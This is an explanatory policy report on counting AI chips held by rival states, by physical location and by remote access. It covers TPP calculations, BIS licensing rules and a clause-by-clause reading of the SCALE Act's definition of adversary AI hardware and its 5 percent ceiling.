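# Counting adversary AI chips by where they are installed and by who can use them remotely

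## What it means for a country to hold AI chips

Several US rules and bills from 2025 and 2026 are meant to limit how much artificial-intelligence (AI) hardware China and other rival states can use. Any such limit requires a count of AI chips, which can be made in two ways. A Location count is the number of AI chips physically installed in given countries, whoever owns or uses them. An Access count is the number of AI chips that given companies can use, including over a network from another country. The totals differ because companies rent chips in other countries. One bill, the SCALE Act of April 2026, combines both counts in a single definition.

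An AI chip is a processor that performs huge numbers of multiplications and additions in parallel, the main arithmetic in a neural network. Developers use these chips for research, training models and running the finished models, according to *AI Chip Users*, a dataset from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs) from the US company Nvidia. An AI data center is a building or campus that houses thousands of AI chips, with the power supply, cooling and network links they need. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that analysts use as a yardstick, draws up to 700 watts, and Epoch AI estimates that a whole data center draws roughly twice as much power as its chips. A data center with 10,000 H100s therefore needs about 14 megawatts.

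Governments care about the quantity of these chips because one chip alone is nearly useless for building a leading model. *Behind AI, a massive infrastructure is changing geopolitics* (Lehdonvirta, 2023) estimates that training ChatGPT would take about 288 years on a single GPU of the kind found in a high-end home computer. A thousand such GPUs would need about 105 days, if the work divided perfectly. In his Senate testimony, *AI and the American Dream* (2026), former National Security Council official David Feith argued that computing power also determines how many experiments a laboratory can run and how widely it can deploy the result. Feith was arguing for tighter controls, but he could point to executives at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek who have publicly named limited access to advanced chips as a major constraint.

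There is also a more practical reason to count chips, which is that they come from a few suppliers and pass through customs. Talent, data and energy matter too, but China has plenty of each. *Beyond Chips*, a review of the controls by the American Action Forum, a policy institute, describes computing power as one of the few AI inputs that are both scarce and open to supply-chain control. It also cites DeepSeek's models as a sign that better technique can make up for some missing hardware. A chip total is therefore a proxy for national capability, and probably a better guide to what a country can attempt than to what it will achieve.

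### Licences, BIS and Country Group D:5

The main US tool for limiting the quantity is the export licence, a government's permission to send a controlled item to a particular destination and recipient. US law extends the licence requirement to reexports, meaning shipments from one foreign country to another, and to transfers within a foreign country. Whether renting out a chip over a network counts as an export is legally disputed.

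The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides on licences and enforces the controls. Its rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which give each type of controlled item a category number. Category 3A090 covers advanced AI chips, and 4A090 covers computers that contain them.

Country Group D:5 is the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo. It includes China, and *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, notes that China here includes Hong Kong. BIS names Macau separately, so its rules repeat the phrase "Macau or a destination specified in Country Group D:5".

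A licensing rule can depend on where chips are installed or on which company uses them, and BIS applies both criteria in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). For chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200, the successor to the H100, BIS moved exports from the United States to users in China and Macau from a presumption of denial (refusal unless the applicant shows why not) to case-by-case review. It kept the presumption of denial for users elsewhere if they or their parent companies are headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. This Headquarters test treats a company as Chinese wherever it operates. As a result, a Chinese company could face a stricter policy for a data center in Malaysia than for one in Shanghai.

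### Total processing performance

BIS separates advanced chips from ordinary ones mainly by total processing performance, or TPP. The definition, as BIS restated it in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations (multiply two numbers, add a third) that the chip can perform per second at its theoretical peak, in trillions. The TPP formula includes a factor of 2 because manufacturers' datasheets count each of these as two operations. TPP is therefore the datasheet's figure in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each input. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits has a TPP of 4,800, and so does one that performs 300 trillion at 16 bits. A TPP of 4,800 is enough by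 itself to bring a data-center chip under the strictest part of 3A090. Chips with a lower TPP can also fall under 3A090 if their TPP is high for their area of silicon.

For the H100 there is one trap. The specification from NVIDIA lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the standard version, but that figure assumes sparsity, a technique that skips part of the arithmetic when enough of a model's numbers are zero. The NVIDIA datasheet has a footnote giving half the figure without sparsity, and BIS counts only the figure without it. The sum is then:

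3,958 ÷ 2 = 1,979 trillion operations per second

1,979 × 8 bits = 15,832 TPP

The 16-bit figures give the same number, because the chip does half as many operations on inputs twice as long. At 64 bits, the precision used in scientific computing, the H100 would score only 67 × 64 = 4,288, below the 4,800 threshold. But BIS uses the highest value at any bit length, so the H100 still exceeds the threshold.

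TPP is a single number, so it can be added up across different kinds of chip. The EAR's instructions to licence applicants, as CustomsMobile reproduces them, require them to add up the TPP of every chip in the shipment. A server with eight H100s has a total TPP of 126,656. Researchers more often use H100-equivalents, which work in nearly the same way. Epoch AI divides a chip's peak 8-bit operations, without sparsity, by the H100's, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

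Comparing three versions of the H100 shows most clearly what the sum leaves out. The TPP column below is calculated from the operations listed in Nvidia's two specifications, halved to remove sparsity.

| Version | TPP | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Fastest chip-to-chip link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 SXM | 15,832 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 900 GB/s |
| H100 NVL | 13,364 | 94 GB | 3.9 TB/s | 600 GB/s |
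| H100 PCIe | 12,104 | 80 GB | 2 TB/s | 600 GB/s |

The NVL version has about 10 percent more TPP than the PCIe version but nearly twice the memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between the memory and the processor. It also has better memory than the SXM version but lower TPP. Memory bandwidth matters most for running finished models, where the processor often waits for data. The best-known example is the H20, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Feith attributes its usefulness for large-scale deployment to its enhanced memory bandwidth. BIS has partly accepted that bandwidth matters. Under its January 2026 rule, a chip qualifies for case-by-case review only if it is below both 21,000 TPP and 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth.

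TPP also leaves out the links between chips. Training a large model means splitting the work over thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. Ten thousand chips in one well-connected data center can therefore do things that the same chips cannot do in a hundred scattered server rooms, although their TPP is the same in both cases.

TPP measures a chip's theoretical peak performance, so a chip sitting in a warehouse has the same TPP as an identical one running day and night. Age doesn't change TPP either, although older chips fail more often and cost more to run for the same output. NVIDIA, citing April 2026 benchmarks, says producing a million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) with one open model costs about $0.09 on an H100 and $0.02 on its newer B200. Software may explain part of that gap, since the two chips ran different programs in the test.

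TPP is still a reasonable unit for a legal limit because an official can compute it from a datasheet, unlike utilisation. But two countries with the same total TPP may have quite unequal hardware.

### Whose chip is it?

Suppose the eight-H100 server stands in a data center in Johor, Malaysia. A Singapore company owns and operates it. A laboratory in Beijing has rented the whole machine for a year and trains models on it over the internet. Nvidia designed the chips in California. (The example is invented.)

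The eight chips are Malaysian by installation, Singaporean by ownership, Chinese by use, and American by design, so whose chips they are depends on which of these is counted. An Access count for Chinese companies includes all eight, although a Location count for China includes none. Conversely, if a Brazilian company rented a server in Shanghai, the server's chips would be in China's Location count but not in the Access count for Chinese companies.

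Most leading AI developers do not own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Epoch AI estimates that Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle control about two-thirds of the world's AI computing power, while OpenAI and Anthropic depend almost entirely on such companies for theirs.

Published statistics are sometimes cited for something they don't measure. American Action Forum writes that US firms control a large share of global computing capacity, citing late-2025 shares of 67 percent for Nvidia, 18 percent for Google and 11 percent for Amazon. Those shares evidently count chips by the company that designed them. Nvidia sells most of its chips, so an Nvidia chip in Shenzhen would count towards the combined 96 percent. Counting by location, the market-research firm Synergy put the US share of the world's computing capacity at only 54 percent in 2025, though its estimate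 may not cover the same hardware.

Academic research on "compute sovereignty", a country's control over the computing power it depends on, has tried to distinguish these facts. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025), in *AI Compute Sovereignty*, separate three levels: how much AI computing power is on a country's territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centers, and the nationality of the chip vendors. They surveyed nine large public cloud providers from the United States, China and Europe, which together hold about 70 percent of the global market. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that 132 of the 225 cloud regions (clusters of connected data centers) had AI chips, and that these were spread over 33 countries. It also reports that only the United States, China and a handful of European countries had AI data centers on their own soil run by a domestic provider.

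The survey found 26 such regions located in the United States and 22 in China. It counted regions rather than chips, so a site with a few hundred old GPUs counts the same as one with a hundred thousand new ones. It also left out smaller providers and private data centers. These limits make the survey poor evidence of how many chips each country has, though it is good evidence of which countries depend on which others.

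The scheme has a larger gap for this question because none of its three levels covers the user. It assigns the server in Johor to Malaysia, Singapore and the United States, but not to China, even though a Chinese laboratory has exclusive use of the server for the year.

*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) takes a legal approach. A state can claim jurisdiction over what happens on its territory and over its own nationals, including companies, when they act abroad. Malaysia could therefore claim jurisdiction over the server because it is located there, Singapore because a Singapore company runs it, and China through the laboratory. The paper stresses that such a claim does not amount to control, which depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation, and agreements between states.

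To see how often host and operator differ, researchers gathered public information on 775 existing and planned data center projects outside the United States. US companies operated 18 percent of the projects but 48 percent of their investment value, a proxy for computing capacity. Chinese companies operated 8 percent of the projects and 5 percent of the value. The data end in 2024, and the researchers could not identify the operators of projects with 36 percent of the value. The US share is calculated over all projects, including those, so identifying more operators could raise it but not lower it. American companies therefore operate projects with roughly half of the investment that a Location count would credit to other countries.

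### Stock and flow

Any of these counts can measure a stock, which is all the hardware in place at a given time, or a flow, which is the hardware suppliers ship or rent out during a period. If a country starts the year with 1,000,000 H100-equivalents, receives 200,000 and scraps 50,000, the flow into the country is 200,000 and its stock at the end of the year is 1,150,000.

Most export controls act on flows, because a licence concerns a shipment. Under the January 2026 rule, for example, an exporter must show that the total TPP of a product sent to China and Macau will be no more than half the total TPP of the same product shipped to customers in the United States for use there, counted from the product's launch. If 400,000 units have gone to American customers, up to 200,000 may go to China and Macau. The calculation excludes chips China already has, smuggled chips, Chinese-made chips and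 chips that Chinese companies rent elsewhere. Each additional model that qualifies has its own allowance.

Production estimates are also flows. Feith cites a forecast from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that Huawei would make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, against 6.89 million for the United States. The US figure must refer to chips of American design, since factories in Taiwan make most of them. Even if the forecast is right, how much hardware China holds also depends on earlier years and on imports, and estimates of that total vary widely.

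Renting makes the distinction harder to apply. If the Beijing laboratory's lease in Johor ends on 30 November, an Access count taken on 31 December includes none of the eight chips it had for eleven months. Counting chip-hours instead would include that use, but would not distinguish eight chips for a full year from eighty chips for a tenth of a year. Both come to 70,080 chip-hours, although with eighty chips the laboratory could run a job ten times as large during those five weeks.

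## The SCALE Act's definition of adversary AI hardware

John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, introduced the SCALE Act, which combines a Location count with an Access count, on 15 April 2026. Section 5 of the *Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) defines the amount of "adversary AI hardware" as the amount that is

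- "installed across all countries of concern"; or
- "accessible to any entity of concern", including through remote access to hardware installed outside those countries.

The countries of concern are China (with Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia. The Secretary of State can add others, but only from Country Group D:5 as it stood on 1 January 2026. Malaysia is not in that group, so the Secretary could not add it no matter how many chips it hosted for Chinese companies.

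The bill uses the defined term only to set the threshold (5 percent of the AI hardware in the United States) above which the Commerce Department must presume against further licences. Early coverage gave the term little attention. MeriTalk, a trade publication, focused on the separate limit on how powerful each exported chip may be. *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*, in the newsletter ChinaTalk, described the bill as a shift away from capping China's total, although the 5 percent limit is such a cap.

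In June 2026, the American Institute of Physics's *Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports (SCALE) Act of 2026* (2026) listed no co-sponsors for the bill and no action after its introduction. No agency or court has had reason to interpret the text, so the interpretations below are based on its wording.

### One total, two totals or a choice

The two halves of the definition overlap heavily, and the total depends on what "or" means. Suppose that the countries of concern contain 1,000,000 H100-equivalents, and that entities of concern can use 990,000 of them. Branch offices of foreign companies have the other 10,000 to themselves. Abroad, entities of concern own 150,000 and rent 250,000. (All these figures are invented.)

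| Reading of "or" | Calculation | Adversary total |
|---|---|---|
| One group: a chip counts once if it meets either test | 1,000,000 + 150,000 + 250,000 | 1,400,000 |
| Two totals, added together | 1,000,000 + 1,390,000 | 2,390,000 |
| Either total, at the government's choice | none | 1,000,000 or 1,390,000 |

The first reading is the most natural. A shop that offers a discount to customers who are students or under 25 does not give a 20-year-old student the discount twice. The bill's statement of policy also supports this reading. It aims to stop an adversary from approaching parity with the United States "through any combination of indigenous production, import, or third-party access", and a combination has to include all the sources.

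The choice reading isn't absurd, though, because the definition joins two descriptions of an amount with "or". If the Commerce Department wanted to approve more licences, it could argue that either amount satisfies the Act and use the 1,000,000 figure.

Nothing in the bill supports adding the two totals, except perhaps its loose repetition of "aggregate". But an agency could add them by accident if separate offices estimated the chips in China and the chips Chinese companies can use. Adding a phrase such as "counting each item once" to the bill would prevent this.

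In the example, the second half of the definition alone gives 1,390,000, more than 99 percent of the combined figure. The real proportion would probably be similar. Any entity organised under the laws of a country of concern is an entity of concern, so every company registered in China is one. Nearly all AI chips in China presumably have such an owner or operator, which makes them "accessible to any entity of concern" regardless of their location.

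The first half adds little. It covers the servers of foreign embassies and hardware that a foreign company runs through a branch rather than a Chinese subsidiary. It may also cover machines that belong to private individuals, since the bill does not define "entity" and in one place refers to "persons or entities" as if the two were different. It also settles the case of the server in Shanghai that a Brazilian company rents, where the Chinese owner has the machine but has promised its use to the renter.

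The first half of the definition is still worth keeping because it simplifies the evidence. To count a chip in China, the government would only have to show that the chip is there, without finding out who can use it.

The Access count is the newer part of the idea. Moolenaar had proposed a limit on China's total computing power in an August 2025 letter to the Commerce Secretary, published by the House Select Committee on China (2025). That total combined China's own chip production with the chips sold into China. He wanted rentals from US cloud companies to face the same per-chip performance limit as sales, but did not count them toward the total.

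### The bill's other counts

The bill measures adversary hardware in two other places, and uses different words in each. Section 3(a) tells the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence to establish metrics. These must cover, among other things, hardware that is either "located" in a country of concern or under the ownership or control of an entity of concern. Section 3(b) then requires a report to Congress after each update of the metrics. The report has seven parts:

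- **A:** hardware installed in each country of concern, by quarter, split into hardware from designers that are entities of concern and hardware produced elsewhere and imported
- **B:** hardware installed outside those countries that an entity of concern owns or controls
- **C:** hardware installed outside those countries that no entity of concern owns or controls, but that is "legally available" to one through remote access
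- **D:** a breakdown of B by the country of the chip's designer
- **E:** the combined total of A, B and C, as a percentage of the hardware that is physically in the United States and "intended for use within" it
- **F:** a breakdown of the US hardware by the country of the designer
- **G:** a technical comparison of the adversary's most advanced hardware with the state of the art

A chip can't fall into more than one of A, B and C. It is either inside or outside a country of concern, and chips outside are divided by whether an entity of concern owns or controls them. The combined total in the invented example is therefore 1,000,000 + 150,000 + 250,000 = 1,400,000. The lack of overlap is also fairly strong evidence for reading the definition's "or" as one group.

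The split inside A is less clear. According to an April 2026 report on China's AI supply chain by the House Select Committee on China, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made nearly three million chiplets (pieces of silicon that go into a larger processor) for the Chinese firm Sophgo, which diverted them to Huawei. A Huawei chip built around one of these chiplets has a Chinese designer and a core made in Taiwan, so it arguably belongs in both halves of the split. This would not affect the total for A if officials counted the chip once.

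The three counts come apart in particular cases. In the table, "outside" means in a country such as Malaysia.

| Case | Metrics, section 3(a) | Report total, part E | Definition, section 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips running in a Chinese company's data center in Shanghai | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A Chinese company's chips, still boxed in a Shanghai warehouse | Yes | No, not installed | Probably, through the second half |
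| Chips outside that a Chinese company owns and uses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chips outside that a Chinese company owns but has leased to a Malaysian bank | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Chips outside that a Chinese company lawfully rents from a Singapore company | No, unless a lease is "control" | Yes | Yes |
| The same chips, rented in breach of a US licence rule | No, unless a lease is "control" | No, not "legally available" | Yes |

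Of these differences, the one over unlawful rentals probably matters most. Part C of the report excludes them by using the word "legally", which the definition doesn't contain. Commerce would use the definition to apply the 5 percent limit, but Congress would see the percentage in part E, which could be lower because Chinese companies were renting chips unlawfully. Smuggled chips don't create the same gap once they are installed in China, because part A has no legality requirement.

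The same chip can also be counted in both the adversary total and the US total. If a Beijing laboratory rents a chip in Virginia, the chip falls into part C, which covers everything outside the countries of concern, including the United States. The chip is also physically present in the United States, but whether it is "intended for use within" the country depends on whether the use happens where the chip runs or where the customer is. If the use happens where the chip runs, both totals include the chip.

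Lawyers usually presume that different words in one statute have different meanings. That presumption is weaker here because the bill contains drafting errors. Two provisions refer to export limits set "under subsection (d)", but the limits are in subsection (c), and subsection (d) deals with updating the metrics. The sponsor's summary, *Moolenaar Introduces SCALE Act To Create Objective Chip Export Standards* (House Select Committee on China, 2026), uses yet another term. It applies the 5 percent limit to "adversary-controlled AI hardware", which would not naturally include a machine that a Singapore company owns and runs. The differences may be accidental, but officials would have to apply whichever words became law.

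### What makes a chip "accessible"

Take a cloud provider in Singapore with 10,000 AI chips. Chinese customers are running programs on 600 of them today. Their contracts entitle them to 2,000. Another 3,000 are unrented and open to any customer who pays, and companies from elsewhere have the remaining 5,000 on long leases. (The provider is invented too.) "Accessible to any entity of concern" could then mean:

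- the chips in use, which gives 600
- the chips under contract, which gives 2,000
- the chips a Chinese company has or could rent today, which gives 5,000

Someone could even argue for all 10,000, on the ground that the provider's terms allow Chinese customers to take over any lease that ends.

"Accessible" ordinarily means that somebody can get access, even if they don't. That meaning supports the 5,000 figure, as does the phrase "legally available" in part C. But this reading would make the total very large if, as the committee said in the same April 2026 report, restrictions on reaching advanced chips through the cloud were "non-existent". Nearly every unrented chip at every cloud company outside the countries of concern, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, would then have been legally available to Chinese customers, so adversary hardware would include much of the American cloud industry's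 spare capacity. The 5 percent limit might be exceeded from the first day, and the bill's detailed conditions for approving licences would have little to apply to.

Counting rented chips only when they are in use could understate how many an adversary has access to. The figure would change by the hour, and a laboratory with 2,000 chips under contract could leave them idle on the day of the count. This method would also treat rented chips differently from owned ones, since the bill counts a chip installed in China whether or not anyone is using it.

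Counting the chips an adversary has under contract is a compromise, but it seems the most workable reading of "accessible to". Contracts leave records and give the customer something close to what an owner has. This reading also fits the statement of policy, which is about an adversary "accumulating" hardware. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, uses a figure of roughly this kind, citing reports that China could be renting 670,000 H100-equivalents. If the drafters want a total of this sort, "under contract to" would express it better than "accessible to".

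Even under the contract reading, someone must decide how to count shared chips. A provider may rent the same chip to one Chinese company in the morning and another in the afternoon. The definition refers to hardware accessible to "any" entity of concern, so the chip should count once, but adding up the customers' allocations would count it twice.

The legally available amount can also change without any chip moving. According to Morrison Foerster, since 19 November 2026 BIS has required a licence for advanced chips used in data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another D:5 country. Rentals without a required licence would drop out of part C of the report but stay in the definition's total for as long as the Chinese customer could still use the chips.

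### Who is an entity of concern

An organisation is an entity of concern if it meets any one of four tests:

- it is organised under the laws of a country of concern
- its principal place of business is there
- persons or entities from such countries hold, directly or indirectly, more than 10 percent of its ultimate beneficial ownership
- it belongs to, is under the control of, or acts on behalf of the government of such a country

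The first two tests cover the obvious cases. A company registered in the Cayman Islands but run from Hangzhou, for example, meets the second. Moolenaar said in a June 2026 statement from the House Select Committee on China that the bill covers Chinese companies abroad because China's national security laws bind them anywhere in the world.

The ownership test goes much further. It covers owners who "are nationals of" a country of concern, regardless of where they live or what they think of its government. On the plain text, a start-up incorporated in Delaware, with its only office in San Francisco, is an entity of concern if 40 percent of its shares belong to a founder who is a Chinese citizen and a US permanent resident.

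The start-up would stop being an entity of concern if its founder became a US citizen and gave up Chinese nationality. A founder with both US and Iranian citizenship would still count, because they would still be an Iranian national. Selling shares to investors could also take a company out of the definition, but the test adds up the holdings of "one or more" owners, so reducing the founder's stake may not be enough. Suppose the founder's stake falls to 5 percent, a venture capital fund owns 30 percent of the company, and a Hong Kong family office has put up 20 percent of the fund's money. The bill does not specify how to calculate indirect stakes, but the usual approach is to multiply them, which gives the family office 20 percent of 30 percent, or 6 percent. Adding the founder's 5 percent makes 11 percent, so the start-up is still an entity of concern. It may well not know this, because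 funds often keep their investors' names confidential.

Two other US measures would treat the start-up differently. The Headquarters test in BIS's rules would classify it as an American company. The Affiliates Rule, which BIS issued in September 2025, extends restrictions on blacklisted organisations to the companies they own. Its ownership threshold is 50 percent, and it counts only the stakes of blacklisted owners. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) later suspended that rule until 9 November 2026.

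Selling chips to the start-up inside the United States is not an export, so the bill's licence requirement would normally not apply. But any chips the start-up owned or rented would be accessible to an entity of concern, so they would add to the adversary total. Each server it bought in San Francisco would count towards both the US and adversary totals, and would leave less room under the limit for licensed exports to China.

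The first test could also count large American companies' hardware as adversary hardware. The definition in the House bill has no exception for the Chinese subsidiaries of foreign companies. A US carmaker's subsidiary in Shanghai is organised under Chinese law, so it is an entity of concern. If its engineers can log in to the parent's computing cluster in Texas, that cluster is arguably "accessible" to an entity of concern, and all of it would count under the wider readings of that word.

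For counting chips, the 10 percent ownership test adds little that matters and brings in many companies that few people would call adversaries. Under a 50 percent limit, a Chinese company could take a 49 percent stake in a foreign data center and secure the rest of what it needs by contract, but the access half of the definition already counts any chip the company can use, whoever owns the data center. The 10 percent test may be more useful for deciding who needs a licence, where a mistake leads to an unnecessary application instead of distorting a national total.

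### Remote access and the Secretary's finding

The bill defines "remote access" more narrowly than usual. It covers only access by a foreign person to an item under US jurisdiction, through a network connection and from a different location. The access must be "purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent", a condition that makes sense for punishing a cloud provider but has no obvious role in counting chips. The access also counts only if the Secretary of Commerce determines that the use of the item could pose a serious risk to US national security or foreign policy.

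That last condition makes the count depend on a policy decision. Part C of the report covers hardware available "through remote access". Until the Secretary makes a finding, nothing meets the definition of remote access, so part C is zero. In the invented example, the report's total would then be 1,150,000 instead of 1,400,000, even though Chinese companies would still be using the 250,000 rented chips. The bill does not specify whether one finding can cover all advanced chips or whether the Secretary must make separate findings by model, data center or use.

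The effect on the definition of adversary hardware is less certain. The definition covers hardware accessible to an entity of concern, "including through remote access", and "including" normally introduces an example. A rented chip could therefore be accessible in the ordinary sense even without a finding about it. But it would be strange for Congress to define "remote access" so carefully and then not apply that definition to the count. Both readings are defensible, and in the example the choice between them changes the count by 250,000 H100-equivalents.

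Requiring a finding of risk makes more sense in a law that gives the government power to restrict something. The Remote Access Security Act, a separate House bill, concerns such a power, and the requirement keeps it from reaching every ordinary use of the internet. When a law calls for a measurement, the same requirement lets the official whom the total is supposed to constrain decide what the total includes.

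Other elements of the definition are also unclear. A Chinese engineer working at a keyboard inside the Johor data center is in the same location as the chips, so this is probably not remote access, even though the engineer clearly has access to them. "A cloud computing service" could mean anything from renting a whole machine to sending questions to a finished model. According to IAPS, the Senate version of the Remote Access Security Act covers only the rental of basic computing infrastructure, while the House version appears to extend to software services. The SCALE Act doesn't address this distinction. If a Chinese company pays to use an AI model that runs in Virginia, a broad reading would count the chips that process its questions. The narrower reading, that the customer has access to the model's answers but not to an "item" of hardware, seems more natural.

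### Which chips are AI hardware

"AI hardware" means anything classified in export-control categories 3A090 and 4A090 or a related category ending in ".z", plus anything else the Secretary of Commerce designates by regulation. BIS created the ".z" categories in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (Federal Register, 2023) to identify products that are classified in other categories because of another feature, such as encryption, but contain chips as powerful as those in 3A090.

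Read literally, the definition covers some things that are not chips. Two of the ".z" categories cover software, and category 3A090 includes stand-alone high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that manufacturers mount next to an AI processor, which does no arithmetic and has no TPP. The definition could also lead to counting the same chips twice, because an H100 is a 3A090 item and a server with eight of them is a 4A090 item. Adding the eight chips' 126,656 TPP to the server's 126,656 TPP would double the true figure, so the count has to use either chips or servers, not both.

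For processors, the Bureau of Industry and Security uses TPP together with performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres. A data-center chip is in 3A090 if it has

- a TPP of at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a density of 5.92 or more; or
- a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or at least 1,600 with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

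Applying these thresholds to some well-known Nvidia chips, with their published or widely reported speeds and silicon areas, gives the following results.

| Chip | TPP | Density | In 3A090? |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 15,832 | 19.4 | Yes |
| RTX 4090 (a gaming card) | 5,285 | 8.7 | Yes |
| A100 (2020) | 4,992 | 6.0 | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | No |
| V100 (2017) | 2,000 | 2.5 | No |

The H20 misses the 2,400 threshold by 32 points, so it is not AI hardware under the bill unless the Secretary designates it. This is awkward for the bill's purpose, because Moolenaar opposed the sale of H20s to China in 2025. *Moolenaar Proposes New Framework to Keep China Dependent on AI* (House Select Committee on China) rated such chips above the ones China was mass-producing. The April 2026 report also names Nvidia's L20 and L2 as "near-threshold" chips that China can buy legally, and these probably fall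 outside the count for the same reason. The H200 does count. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) relaxed its licensing policy for that chip in January without changing the chip's category, so every H200 that reaches China under a licence adds to the adversary total.

Huawei's main AI chips also count. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) lists the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D as 3A090 chips. The list is illustrative, so newer, unlisted models can also qualify. Feith told the Senate that one newer model, the Ascend 950PR, still lagged the H100. But a chip can be far behind the H100 and still fall under 3A090, because the 4,800 TPP threshold is less than a third of the H100's figure.

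BIS also considers Chinese-designed 3A090 chips likely to be subject to US export rules wherever they are made, because their designers use US software or their manufacturers use equipment derived from US technology. A future Chinese chip that used neither might have no US classification. The bill is clearly meant to count such chips, and the Secretary could designate them.

Chips that 3A090 doesn't cover can still do useful AI work. ChinaTalk rates the Ascend 910C slightly below the H20 for training models, yet the bill counts the 910C and leaves out the H20. Gaming cards count only if they reach 4,800 TPP, because 3A090 excludes weaker chips that are not "designed or marketed" for data centers. That exclusion depends on how the manufacturer sells the card, so it applies even to thousands of such cards in a Chinese data center. The definition also follows any successor to the current export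 rules. If BIS lowered the threshold from 2,400 to 2,300 TPP, the H20s already in China would immediately count toward the adversary total.

ChinaTalk's main objection to national chip totals is that they hide differences in quality. It gives the example of two imaginary countries that each have 2 million H100-equivalents. One has about 1.55 million chips, including about 300,000 of the newest, closely connected in a few data centers. The other has about 7 million, mostly older or weaker, with perhaps 50,000 of the newest scattered over several sites. In ChinaTalk's view, only the first country could train the next generation of leading models.

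The bill partly meets this objection by requiring separate totals for processing power, interconnect bandwidth and "memory capacity bandwidth". The last phrase is garbled and could mean either the amount of memory or its speed. Memory can sensibly be added up across chips, but interconnect bandwidth is harder to add up meaningfully, because a sum of the chips' link speeds, like a sum of TPP, doesn't show whether the chips are in one data center.

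## The SCALE Act's 5 percent ceiling

Under section 3(c)(2) of the U.S. House text of the SCALE Act, the Commerce Department must presume against granting a licence if doing so would bring the adversary total of AI hardware above 5 percent of the AI hardware "physically present in and intended for use within the United States". The licence requirement covers exports, reexports, transfers within a foreign country and remote access, so a cloud provider that wants to rent chips to a Chinese company faces the same test as an exporter.

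The Secretary of Commerce could still approve an application above the ceiling, and the bill gives no criteria for doing so. Staying below the ceiling doesn't entitle anyone to a licence, because section 4 provides that nothing in the Act directs the Secretary to approve sales.

### A shipment of four units

Suppose, using invented figures, that the United States has 1,000 units of AI hardware and China has 40 on its territory, all of which Chinese companies can use. Those companies own another 5 units abroad and rent 3 more there. An American exporter applies for a licence to ship 4 units to China. The ceiling is 5 percent of the US total, or 50 units, and whether the shipment would exceed it depends on whether the units owned and rented abroad count.

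| What counts as adversary hardware | Before the shipment | After the shipment |
|---|---|---|
| Units in China | 40 (4.0%) | 44 (4.4%) |
| Units in China, plus those Chinese companies own or rent abroad | 48 (4.8%) | 52 (5.2%) |
| Units in China, plus those Chinese companies own, rent or could rent abroad | 345 (34.5%) | 349 (34.9%) |

Counting chips by where they are installed leaves the exporter room for 10 more units under the ceiling, but counting them by who can use them remotely leaves room for only 2, so the application for 4 faces a presumption of denial.

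The last row assumes that cloud providers abroad have 300 units that Chinese companies rent or could rent, including the 3 they rent now. If "accessible" covers all 300, the total is nearly seven times the ceiling even without new shipments. The total would still be 30.5 percent if China had no chips at home.

If the count includes every rentable unit, renting out one of the 297 unrented units under a cloud licence would not raise the total, because that unit is already counted. Counting only units under contract avoids this. The wide reading might also cover fewer units once the bill took effect. If a provider needed a licence to rent a unit to a Chinese company, that unit would arguably not be accessible until Commerce granted one.

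The location and access totals also change for different reasons. If a Chinese company moved its 5 units from Malaysia to Shanghai, the location total would rise to 45 and the access total would stay at 48. The ceiling would not prevent the move. If an exporter sent 4 new units to the company's data center in Malaysia, only the access total would rise.

The bill applies the test "for each metric", so processing power, memory and the links between chips each need their own comparison. Suppose the United States had 1,000,000 H100s of the SXM version and China had 50,000 of the NVL version, exactly 5 percent as many chips. Based on the published specifications, China would have 4.2 percent of the American processing power, 3.3 percent of the chip-to-chip link speed and 5.8 percent of the memory bandwidth.

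On the natural reading, exceeding the ceiling on any one metric triggers the presumption, so China would be above the ceiling here because of memory alone. Under that reading, adding a metric could make the ceiling stricter but never looser. The Secretary could change the metrics starting two years after the first report to Congress. Either the House Foreign Affairs Committee or the Senate Banking Committee could block the removal or modification of a metric, but not an addition, by objecting in writing.

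### The limit on each chip

An application also has to meet a limit on the performance of the individual chip. Commerce may set this limit no higher than 110 percent of the performance of the best chip that an entity of concern makes at scale. If that chip had a TPP of 10,000, the limit would be at most 11,000, and an H100, with a TPP of 15,832, would exceed it. MeriTalk reported the limit as "up to 110% more powerful" than China's own chips, which would make it 21,000 in the same example.

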